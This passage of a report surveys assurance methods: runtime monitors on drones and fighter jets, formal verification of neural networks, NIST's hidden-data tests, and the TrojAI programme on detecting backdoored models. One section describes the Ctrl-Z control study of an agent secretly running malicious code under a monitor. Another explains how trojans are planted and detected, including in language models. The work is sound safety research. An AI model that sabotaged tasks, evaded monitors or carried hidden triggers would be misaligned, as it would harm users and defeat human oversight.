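The proof relies on Clang, the compiler that processes the C code, and on a model of what compiled code does. It covers only code compiled with Clang's optimisations turned off, and it assumes that functions such as `brake` do not damage the monitor's memory.

The verifier is also weak on decimal arithmetic. It checks that both versions do the same operations in the same order, but it does not work out the results. It can therefore reject a correct program, for instance when the compiler has divided 150 by 255 in advance and the specification has not. For the same reason, the proof cannot show that rounding errors are harmless.

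### Flights with drones

Copilot's flights started as research. Galois tested it on a NASA drone, with monitors that checked for failures in the pitot tubes, which measure airspeed. Goodloe, Scott and Perez acknowledge in their slides, *An Assured Open-Source Framework for Runtime Verification*, that in those years the team never argued to flight-safety officials that a monitor reduced a known hazard. NASA engineers later asked whether Copilot could protect drones from unsafe changes of autopilot mode and from getting too close to other aircraft. Such monitors would count as critical flight software, so the team adopted NASA's formal development rules and documentation.

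Ancel and colleagues describe a flight at Langley on 16 March 2022, in which an eight-rotor drone flew a 1.6 km triangle over a partly simulated city. Safeguard monitored the boundaries, a second program estimated the risk to people below, and a third chose whether to continue, hold position, return or land. The monitor derived from Copilot listed the modes that the autopilot could safely enter at that moment, so that the emergency system would not order one that was unsafe or unavailable.

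The team set the thresholds so that alarms would go off, and the system chose a response at each of seven points on the route, but the drone's autopilot did not receive the commands. The flight therefore tested whether the system could detect problems and choose responses. The team left the takeover for later flights.

NASA still uses Copilot for drone test flights and with rovers, according to the Copilot (2026) release announcement. Engineers can now also use it to write an application's own control logic, which might suit a simple backup controller.

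### The system that pulls fighter jets up

The best evidence for run-time assurance comes from crewed aircraft. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up, and returns control to the pilot. The Air Force Research Laboratory developed it with Lockheed Martin and NASA (Weber, 2024, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*). In the F-16, flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of pilot deaths.

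The untrusted controller here is the pilot, who may be disoriented, overloaded or unconscious from the forces of a turn. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes a cockpit video of Auto-GCAS's fourth confirmed save.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Any such count depends on a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, but there is little doubt about the outcome when an unconscious pilot is heading for the ground. The laboratory also estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these F-16 deaths, but that is a forecast and deserves less weight than the saves.

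Pilots would not accept a system that took over the controls during ordinary low flying. According to Air Combat Command, one of the system's design rules is to activate only when a collision would otherwise happen. It therefore has to wait until close to the last moment, which it can do because engineers know very precisely how an F-16 climbs.

The idea dates from the mid-1980s, and the Air Force adopted it nearly 30 years later. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, attributes part of the delay to data storage, which was not good enough for operational aircraft at the time. The prospect of saving money by losing fewer jets finally persuaded the Pentagon.

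### Would this work for a language-model agent?

Auto GCAS works because the aircraft can measure its distance from the ground, pulling up is nearly always safe, and there are usually a few seconds to do it. These conditions hold only partly for a language-model agent, which acts by running commands, editing files, sending email or making purchases.

Some limits on an AI agent are easy to measure, so a small program outside the model can enforce them. It can inspect each action before it takes effect and refuse any payment over $500 or any change outside one folder. In 2025, Wang, Poskitt and Sun at Singapore Management University published AgentSpec, a language for writing such rules. Each rule specifies an event, a condition to check and a response, much like a Copilot trigger. Now that AI can write proofs quickly, proving such a checker correct should take little work.

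Most of what people want from an agent is harder to measure. A rule can stop it from emailing anyone outside the company, but nobody can write a stream that turns false when the agent sends a colleague a misleading summary.

A common substitute is a second language model that reads the agent's actions and rates how suspicious they look. Bhatt and colleagues tested this in *Ctrl-Z* (2025) on an agent they had set up to run malicious code secretly while it did system-administration work. When a command looked suspicious, their system had the agent generate more versions of it and used those to decide whether to block it. The best version of the system cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 58 to 7 per cent. But a language model is a poor fit for the trusted part of a Simplex design, because it is about as complex as the agent it watches and nobody can prove how it will behave.

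An agent often has a better fallback than a drone because it can stop. An unpaid invoice can wait for a person, and someone can restore deleted files from a backup. But an agent that stops halfway through changing a database may leave it unusable, and no one can take back an email that has been read. Agents also have no equivalent of the 777's old controller, a well-understood system that can do the whole job. A weaker model could take over but would produce worse results, and a person would be much slower.

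A monitor on an aircraft has warning of a collision because the distance to a wall shrinks steadily, but an AI agent can go from harmless to disastrous in one command. However, an agent's monitor can usually hold that command for as long as necessary, which is impossible in flight. Harm spread over hundreds of ordinary-looking commands is a harder problem, because there is no known way to measure how close the agent is to completing such a plan.

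Engineers can build in some distance between normal operation and harm, though. For machines that change state in separate steps, Sha and colleagues define the safety margin as the number of hazardous states between the two. Their example is the childproof cap on a medicine bottle, which must be pushed down before it will open. An agent would have a similar margin if its delete command only moved files to a bin, and a separate program outside the agent's control emptied the bin a week later.

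## What can be proved about a neural network, and who built the tools?

Engineers who certify aircraft software trace each piece of code back to a requirement, which helps them find code that no requirement calls for. They cannot trace the parts of a trained neural network in this way. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, NASA's Alwyn Goodloe explains that engineers normally refine each requirement into a precise statement of what the program must do, which he calls an actionable specification. The developers of a network that recognises birds may have gigabytes of pictures, but they cannot write such a specification for a hummingbird.

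The usual tests do not help much either. For the most critical aircraft software, tests must exercise every decision in the code. A network's code contains hardly any decisions and consists mostly of multiplications and additions, so a few inputs can run all of it. Cofer (2023) warns in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a talk from the aerospace company Collins, that full coverage of this kind cannot reveal unintended behaviour or a gap in the training data.

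A network is still a mathematical formula, though, and it is possible to prove things about formulas.

### A proof about two units

Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. The most common function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Here is a tiny network with two such units, whose inputs x₁ and x₂ can be anything from 0 to 1:

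y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose y must never be negative. A tester could try a million pairs of inputs without finding a violation, but the inputs between those pairs would remain untested. A *network verifier* is a program that proves or refutes a property of a trained neural network over a whole region of inputs.

The method that takes the least computation is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest value each quantity could have. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU leaves it unchanged. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1. This bound is true but too weak, because the calculation combines a first term that is 0 only when x₁ = 0 with a second term that is 1 only when x₁ = 1.

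A tighter method replaces the awkward ReLU with a straight line above it. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. Putting x₁ − x₂ in place of z gives

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = (x₁ + 3x₂ − 1)/2,

which is at least −1/2. This is closer, but still not a proof.

Splitting the problem in two settles it:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second unit passes on x₁ − x₂, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂.
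- If x₁ < x₂, the second unit gives 0, so y = x₁ + x₂.

Neither can be negative, so y ≥ 0 for every allowed input.

A network with n units may have 2ⁿ cases to check, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

Verifiers usually do much better than the worst case. In the example, the first unit never needed splitting because its input cannot be negative. In a larger network, splitting one unit tightens the bounds on others, so many of them no longer need splitting. This mixture of bounding and splitting is called branch and bound. If the property is false, the verifier may find a counterexample, an input that anyone can run through the network to see the violation.

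### How a collision-avoidance table became a test case

The field's oldest benchmark comes from ACAS Xu, a system that tells a drone how to turn to avoid another aircraft. *Verification of ML* (Katz, 2018) describes it as a project of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). For each situation, a computer scores five advisories in advance: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. In flight, the system looks up the situation and picks the advisory with the best score.

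The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Its designers thinned it by a factor of 180, to 120 million situations and a little over 2 gigabytes. That was still too large for older certified flight computers, which required less than about 120 megabytes, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen describe training neural networks to imitate the table. Julian and Kochenderfer were at Stanford University and Owen was at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The FAA sponsored the work.

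With ordinary training, the network's scores were close to the table's, but it often ranked the wrong advisory first. For turn advisories, it agreed with the table only 72 to 74 per cent of the time. The team then penalised errors more heavily when they lowered the best advisory's score or raised another's, and agreement rose to 90 to 94 per cent. One big network was about fifty times slower than looking up scores in the table, so the team replaced it with 45 small ones, each for a different combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft reach the same height. Together they need less than 3 megabytes.

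In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had slightly fewer near-collisions than the table (1.45 per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.47), though they reversed the direction of a turn a little more often. Julian and colleagues attributed the improvement to the network's smoother outputs between the table's points.

These networks were unusually well suited to verification because they were realistic but small, with five inputs each, and the engineers already knew a lot about what the right answers were. Nobody knows as much about most networks. According to Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, the designers of the collision-avoidance software wrote nine of the properties themselves.

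### Reluplex and Marabou

Before 2017, specialised verifiers could handle networks with about 20 hidden units. The ACAS Xu networks that Katz and colleagues verified at Stanford had 300 each. Their program, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve sets of linear equations and inequalities. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, temporarily allows values that don't match the ReLU function, and corrects the mismatches one at a time. It splits a unit into two cases only after correcting it five times. After it had split about a tenth of the units, the bounds on the variables often determined which case applied to each of the others.

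Some of the results were:

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores well enough | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | Proved for all |
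| If the intruder is near and coming from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| If the height difference is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| If the height difference is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted |

The two properties were refuted for different reasons. In one case, the team judged the 35 failures acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory. The property itself was wrong, which is a validation problem. In the other case, the network did disagree with the table, and the team planned to retrain the network.

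The 41 proofs in the top row took about 110 hours in total. Reluplex also rounds its numbers, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their checks on the rounding error do not guarantee a correct answer.

Marabou, from Stanford and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, is the successor to Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes one important addition, a certificate that a separate, simpler program can check, much as Rocq checks the proofs that Claude writes. Marabou produced certificates for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu problems. The checker confirmed more than 99.99 per cent of their 1.46 million final cases, and another solver confirmed the rest.

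Researchers have also used Marabou outside aviation. They found situations in which a robot's navigation network would send it round in circles for ever, including some that other search methods had missed. They later saw such loops on the real robot. They also checked whether users of a computing cluster could get their jobs scheduled earlier by lying about the resources they needed. Users could not do so for most of the workloads tested, but they could in some cases.

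Public money was behind most of this work, but not every step:

| Step | Who paid | Who built it |
|---|---|---|
| Compressing ACAS Xu into networks | FAA | Stanford and MIT Lincoln Laboratory |
| Reluplex (2017) | Intel, in part | Stanford |
| Marabou | DARPA, the FAA, the US National Science Foundation, Israeli research funds and several companies | Stanford and the Hebrew University |
| Marabou 2.0 (2024) | US, Israeli, British, Chinese and European research funds, Ford and two Stanford centres | The same two universities, with others in Britain and China |

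Stanford University's *Marabou* page lists the tool's funders. DARPA does not appear among the funders of version 2.0, so Marabou seems to have continued after losing its defence funding. The FAA's most important contribution was probably the problem, because Reluplex needed a real network with known requirements, which a university would have struggled to produce alone.

### DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme

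DARPA supported Marabou through its Assured Autonomy programme, which ran from 2018 to 2023. According to the programme's tools portal, which hosts *The Marabou Framework for Verification and Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, the programme's subject was "continual assurance" of physical machines with learned components. The idea was to make a safety argument at the design stage and keep checking it while the machine was in use, combining the proofs in this section with the runtime monitors in the previous section.

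Vanderbilt University developed another of the programme's tools, NNV. It computes, layer by layer, the set of outputs that the whole set of allowed inputs can produce. In the two-unit example, the inputs form a square. The second ReLU cuts the square along its diagonal, and each of the two triangles gives outputs between 0 and 2. No output is negative, so the property holds. Tran and Xiang (2020) explain in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* that the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units, which is the 2ⁿ problem in geometric form. NNV can instead use simpler shapes that enclose the true set, which is faster but may fail to prove a property that is true.

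Collins tried Marabou on a collision-avoidance network from Boeing, and Cofer presented the results in 2023. When two aircraft flew in the same direction and were less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned its aircraft away, as intended. But when an intruder was coming towards its aircraft and had reached the minimum distance, the network did not turn the aircraft away.

That is a serious failure for a system whose only job is to avoid collisions. In a related demonstration, however, Collins paired the network with a monitor that predicted where the network's plan would take the aircraft and could switch to a backup planner. The engineers tested this arrangement with a network they had deliberately made defective.

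### Does a good advisory prevent a collision?

Each ACAS Xu property concerns a single advisory. Proving all of them would not show that an aircraft following the advisories avoids every collision, since a series of reasonable turns can still lead to one. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), some of whose staff also work on the ACAS X family, tried to prove this stronger claim for a much simpler problem.

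APL had started with a mathematically verified fallback controller, much like the backup in a Simplex design. Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2021) explain in *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* that the main controller and the fallback can interfere with each other so much that the aircraft makes no progress towards its goal. If the network were provably safe, the fallback would not need to keep interrupting it.

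In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues set up a two-dimensional game in which two aircraft fly towards each other at constant horizontal speed and can only accelerate up or down. The intruder steers to cause a collision, while a network with two layers of 16 units steers the other aircraft to avoid it. The researchers divided the possible situations into 23.2 million small cubes. In about 185,000 of these, the network's aircraft could escape only by taking the right action immediately.

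A solver proved the network safe in 21,400 of those cubes, about 12 per cent, and found a counterexample in more than 90 per cent of the others. The safety condition was conservative, so not every counterexample necessarily means a crash, but this was still a poor result for a tiny network in a simple game. Only 9.9 per cent of scenarios in a random sample entered one of the critical cubes, so a tester would have learned nothing about the problem from nine in ten simulated flights.

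### NASA looks inside the network

NASA's Ames Research Center has tried to get around the lack of specifications by extracting rules from the network. Pasareanu's *SafeDNN* describes the method. Each ReLU is either on (its output is positive) or off, and certain patterns of on and off tend to go with certain answers. The software finds a likely rule, such as "if these units are on and those are off, the advisory is strong left", and a verifier such as Reluplex tries to prove it.

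These rules can also make other proofs easier. To prove that condition A leads to output B, the team finds a pattern σ in a middle layer, then proves separately that A leads to σ and that σ leads to B. The team used this method to settle a property of ACAS Xu after an attempt at a single large proof had run out of time. A related tool, NNrepair, uses constraint solving to make small changes to a faulty network's weights instead of retraining the whole network.

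An extracted rule describes what the network does, which may not be what it should do. If the network learned from its training data to turn the wrong way, the software could extract that behaviour as a rule and prove that the network follows it. An engineer still has to read the rule and decide whether it is acceptable. That is feasible for a rule about distance and speed, but much harder for one about thousands of pixels.

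SafeDNN is another NASA project whose contributors had several employers. Pasareanu lists affiliations with Ames, the contractor KBR and Carnegie Mellon University, and many students and outside collaborators took part.

Langley's formal methods group now works on convolutional networks, the type most often used for images. According to NASA's *John V Siratt* page, Siratt leads this work for a project on drones that respond to emergencies. He is building a model of the convolution operation in PVS, the proof checker that Langley used for DAIDALUS. He also wrote a PVS library of matrices and vectors that can represent networks with exact or rounded numbers. This could help extend proofs about exact arithmetic to the rounded arithmetic of the network that runs on the drone.

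### The yearly contest

Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers in an annual contest, VNN-COMP. The organisers run all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which discourages guessing. If two tools give different results for a property, the one that returned "false" has to produce a valid counterexample.

The contest has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 11 teams, 13 tools and 30 sets. The 30 sets still include ACAS Xu, which has 186 problems and a total time limit of six hours.

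The 2026 winner was α,β-CROWN, a project now based at the University of Illinois. It also won in 2021, when VNN-COMP (2021) listed its developers at Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern, Columbia and UCLA. It draws straight lines above and below each uncertain ReLU, as in the two-unit example, and adjusts their slopes to get the tightest result. If that is not enough, it splits units and uses the information from each split to improve the bounds. Graphics processors let it handle many cases at once. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* now shows engineers who use the company's MATLAB software how to run it.

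PyRAT, from CEA List, a laboratory of France's atomic and alternative energy commission, came third. It passes shapes called zonotopes through the network. Unlike plain intervals, zonotopes record how quantities depend on each other, for example that x₁ appears in both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. PyRAT can also account for rounding error when it runs on an ordinary processor. It was the only one of the 13 tools from a government laboratory. NNV came fifth, and Marabou, which had come second in 2023, did not take part.

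The runner-up, Vibecheck, was a new tool that researchers at Stony Brook University made in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It beat verifiers that had been in development for years. The success of an AI-written tool makes certificates like Marabou's more important.

Rounding causes problems even in the contest. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the exact conditions by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could in principle count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's inputs to satisfy the conditions exactly, and let the counterexample overrule another tool's proof only if its outputs also satisfied them exactly.

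### How far this is from a frontier model

The largest network in the 2026 contest was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The contest included only 18 questions about VGG16, and its inclusion does not mean that any tool could answer all of them. Some language models have a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many.

Parameter counts are only a rough guide to difficulty. Another benchmark network has up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so the possible inputs are much easier to divide up. The contest's dedicated benchmark for vision transformers, which are related in architecture to language models, uses networks with at most 76,000 parameters. Its only sentence-classification benchmark uses a network with about 4,000 parameters that takes 30 numbers as input.

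A proof can also take much longer when it covers a larger region of inputs. In one of Katz and colleagues' tests, proving that an ACAS Xu advisory stayed the same took 6 seconds for input changes of up to 0.01 and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1. A useful proof about a chatbot would have to cover an enormous region.

Some tools give a weaker guarantee so they can handle larger networks. NNV, for example, has a mode that samples the network's behaviour and gives a statistical bound. The bound can be useful evidence, but it has the same limits as testing.

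Scale may be the easier obstacle. In 2017, the size of network that verifiers could handle rose from about 20 units to 300 in a single step, and AI systems can now help write better verifiers. The worst case would still be exponential, but people could train networks that are easier to verify.

Even an infinitely fast verifier would need a property to check, however. The standard choice for images is local robustness. For a given picture x, it says that every picture x′ within distance δ gets the same label:

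if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ, then N(x′) = N(x).

A proof of robustness is precise, and it rules out some attacks in which a tiny change to an image fools the network. But it doesn't show that the label is right, since a network that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly robust. It also doesn't cover pictures unlike the ones chosen for the test.

Cordeiro and colleagues also note that a specification would ideally cover all the inputs a network will receive in use and no others, but in most cases nobody has a mathematical definition of that set. Researchers usually make do with small regions around the training examples. Goodloe hopes that researchers might one day use topology, the mathematics of shape, to extract usable specifications from large data sets, though he considers this basic research.

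The lack of a specification is as much of an obstacle to proving things about language models as it is to monitoring them at runtime. Someone could define a forbidden string of words exactly, but a model can convey the same information in countless other ways. A later section describes some publicly funded programmes that are looking for other kinds of guarantee for these models.

### What aviation regulators will accept

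Goodloe wrote that civil aviation had no regulatory guidance for assuring AI whose behaviour is unpredictable at the time of certification. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has since done much to fill that gap. Its first draft, in 2021, covered machine learning that assists a person, and a draft for comment in February 2023 added systems that work with a person. Under this guidance, a developer has to show that the training data are suitable and that the network handles new inputs and remains stable under small disturbances.

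Brat's *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance* compared the 2021 draft with the tools NASA already had. Ames's rule-extraction software matched the requirement to verify a trained network against its requirements. NASA also had a method for keeping test data separate from training data. If neighbouring video frames end up in both sets, the test images are almost identical to the training images and the network looks better than it is. But NASA had not yet worked out what a failure of a machine-learning component looks like, which engineers need to know before they can analyse how the failure would affect an aircraft.

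Proof is part of the European approach to certification. In an April 2023 report for EASA, Collins proposed formal methods as an expected way to meet some of the main certification objectives, and according to Cofer the agency validated the proposal. Collins demonstrated the methods on a network that estimates how much longer a part will last. An industry committee, SAE G-34/EUROCAE WG-114, was also drafting a standard for machine learning in aircraft. As of 2023, these were drafts and proposals, and none gave general permission to fly a neural network in a critical role.

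Cofer suggested starting with two groups of networks. The first is networks whose failure would have only minor consequences, which engineers could treat as black boxes and test against their requirements. The second is simple networks, with a few numerical inputs that each have a known range. He thought these could eventually qualify for even the most critical functions, with proof as one way to rule out unintended behaviour. He did not expect complex networks, such as those that interpret camera images, to meet that standard yet.

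ACAS Xu falls into the simple group, but it does not need a neural network. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes shrinking the system's lookup tables with a conventional data structure. Neural networks are hardest to replace in vision, where nobody can yet write the specification.

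## How do public bodies test models on hidden data and under attack?

An examiner who knows who is in each photograph can test a face recognition program by counting its mistakes. Nobody can prove that such a program is correct, because nobody can define mathematically when two photographs show the same person. The face recognition tests that NIST lists go back to FERET, a US government research programme of the 1990s, and NIST now runs such tests all year round.

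NIST uses *sequestered data*, which is test data kept from developers so that they cannot tune their systems to it. A developer who has the test photographs, for example, can adjust a program until it gets them right, but the program may do no better on other photographs.

### Face recognition on unseen photographs

Under NIST's published test plan, any organisation in the world can enter its face technology tests for free. Developers submit compiled software rather than their own scores. NIST runs the software on images it keeps from developers and publishes the error rates under each developer's name. In AFCEA's *NIST Program Helps Unmask Facial Recognition Spoofers*, NIST computer scientist Patrick Grother describes the images as "sort of hidden away". The software is not trained on NIST's photographs first, because customers almost always use such products as supplied. NIST's *Face Technology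 Evaluations* (2016) limits each developer to one entry in the main tests every four months.

The simplest task is verification, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. The program gives each pair a similarity score and accepts the pair if the score reaches a threshold. It can make two kinds of mistake:

- The false match rate (FMR) is the share of pairs of *different* people that it accepts.
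- The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of pairs of the *same* person that it rejects.

Here is a made-up example with 1,000 same-person pairs and 100,000 different-person pairs:

| Threshold | Same-person pairs rejected | FNMR | Different-person pairs accepted | FMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 | 1% | 100 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 30 | 3% | 10 | 0.01% |

A higher threshold keeps out more impostors (fewer false matches) but turns away more of the right people (more false non-matches). A vendor can make either rate look excellent by letting the other get worse, so NIST sets each program's threshold to give the same false match rate and compares the false non-match rates.

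The verification test included more than 350 algorithms in March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. The newcomer Iris ID came 112th on border photographs. Its false non-match rate was 0.0108 at a false match rate of one in a million, so it would turn away about one genuine traveller in 93. Vendors advertise good results, as IDEMIA Public Security (2026) did in August when it announced "top performance" in NIST's test of searches through a database of faces. That publicity is probably one reason companies keep submitting software to a test that could show it performs poorly.

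### Who gets misidentified

NIST's most influential result came from breaking down these error rates by group. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. Few universities could have assembled a similar collection, which included police mugshots, photographs from visa and immigration applications, and pictures taken at US borders.

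False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On the good-quality application photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. They were also more common for women than for men, and for children and the elderly than for the middle-aged. False negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3, and depended more on the algorithm and image quality.

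Some algorithms from China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, the reverse of the usual pattern. This suggests that the mix of faces in the training data was part of the cause, though the researchers did not have access to that data.

Most academic studies had hidden the problem by comparing groups' false negatives at the same false positive rate. But real systems nearly always use one threshold for everybody. Imagine that this threshold gives a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 for one group and 1 in 1,000 for another. The police search a database of 1,000 people, all from the same group as the person in their photograph, who is not in it. If the program makes 1,000 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false match is

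1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1% for the first group, and

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63% for the second.

However, Grother and colleagues found that some of the most accurate search programs had no detectable difference in false positives between groups. They advised anyone who runs such a system to know their algorithm, and preferably to test it on their own images.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025, reports these differences for each verification algorithm. It divides people into 50 groups by region of birth, age and sex. It gives the false match rates for the best and worst groups and the ratio between them, at a threshold where the overall rate is 3 in 100,000. The test is demanding because it compares people within the same group, who tend to look more alike. Buyers can therefore use these results to choose a product instead of relying on general claims that face recognition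 is biased or no longer is.

### A test platform for other kinds of AI

In July 2026 NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which applies the same approach to other tasks. Outside organisations can supply private datasets, each with a task, and learn how well leading models do on their data. Developers supply the models. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three initial tests, all of which give the model text and an image and require an answer in text:

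| Subject | Trials | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reading measurements from quantum dots, tiny devices that trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in human genomes | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost, which combines misses and false alarms |

NIST's (2026) road map has four phases, which should eventually lead to hundreds of tests, some on sensitive government data. NIST plans a public leaderboard and at least one summary report a year. The evaluation period was due to begin in August, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*.

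AITE has produced few results to judge so far. At the launch, NIST had results from one model, an open-source system called "Example Model 1", the only one named in its overview. NIST also warns in its *FAQs* that scores on so few tasks may not carry over to new ones. The face recognition tests became useful because they attracted hundreds of competing products, and AITE has not yet attracted a comparable number.

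### Guidance and measurement

NIST is better known in AI policy for its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in January 2023 for organisations that build or use AI. It sorts their work into four functions: govern (decide who is responsible), map (work out how people will use the system and whom it could harm), measure (test for those harms) and manage (act on the results). A hospital that follows the framework will know to measure a diagnostic model's errors, but the framework does not include a test or a pass mark.

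The framework is also easier to change for political reasons than an error rate is. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In March 2026, NIST listed a revised framework among its upcoming work.

A newer draft, the TEVV-Athlon (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation), covers testing in more detail. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method that helps organisations design evaluations for their own purposes. It is still guidance, and its value will depend on how well each organisation carries out the tests.

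Dioptra, free software from NIST, comes closer to measurement because a team can use it to test a model under different attacks and defences and record how its performance changes. But the team chooses the model, the data and the attacks, and can keep a bad result to itself, whereas a vendor in the face recognition tests controls only the software it submits.

### Telling tampered models from clean ones

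An ordinary accuracy test, even on hidden data, can miss deliberate sabotage. Someone who tampers with a model during training can make it behave normally until a trigger appears in its input. For example, a road-sign classifier might read every sign correctly except those with a certain sticker. This hidden behaviour is called a trojan or a backdoor, and testers who don't know the trigger are unlikely to find it by chance.

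IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a programme called TrojAI to find such models. NIST did most of the testing, with help from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories. The detectors came from universities, companies and nonprofits, including Purdue University and SRI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the results.

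Between 2020 and 2024 the testers produced 19,264 models in 27 sets and put trojans in about half of the models. The first sets contained image classifiers. Later sets included models that analyse text, play simple games or detect malicious software, and finally language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

For each set, NIST released some of the models publicly, with labels that identified the tampered ones, and kept the rest hidden. Teams used the public models to build a detector, a program that estimates the probability that a model contains a trojan. NIST then ran the detector on the hidden models, on a machine with no network connection. It withheld these models from the teams because IARPA wanted automatic tools, and people might have identified the tampered models by hand.

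At first NIST scored trojan detectors using cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. If a model is clean and the detector gives a probability *p* that it has a trojan, the penalty is −ln(1 − *p*). That is 0.69 for *p* = 0.5, 2.3 for *p* = 0.9 and infinite for *p* = 1. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme answers, and spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities instead of improving detection.

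NIST later switched its main measure to the area under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that the detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen tampered model than to a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

**Detection.** Teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in the model's numbers. It is fast, but it gets worse as models get larger, because there are more places to hide a small change. Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that reliably produces a particular wrong answer. If one exists, someone may have planted it. This takes much more computing but worked better on larger models. Some of its best results were:

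| Models | Date of round | Hidden test models | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Image classifiers | February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 |
| Classifiers of positive and negative text | March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Object detectors | February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 |
| Players of a simple maze game | August 2023 | 296 | 1.00 |
| Detectors of malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
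| Language models | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

These results are good, but an AUC above 0.9 is not enough to screen every model on the internet. A detector might catch 90 per cent of tampered models and wrongly flag 10 per cent of clean ones. If one model in 1,000 is tampered with, screening 1,000 models would produce about 100 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 correct ones. In TrojAI, half the models had trojans, so an alarm was far more likely to be right.

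False alarms were a persistent problem in the programme too, partly because clean models can develop something very like a trojan without tampering. If the cows in a classifier's training images mostly stand on grass, it may label anything on grass a cow. Trigger inversion can find that weakness, but cannot easily distinguish it from one that someone planted deliberately.

The perfect score on language models is the least well supported result in the table, because there were only 12 hidden models and their triggers and responses were fixed strings of text. Researchers later tried the four best detectors on another 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably. Performance varied widely and at worst was about as good as guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker trojans had made little difference. Reese and colleagues regard large language models as an unsolved security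 problem, since a trigger could be an abstract topic or the course of a conversation.

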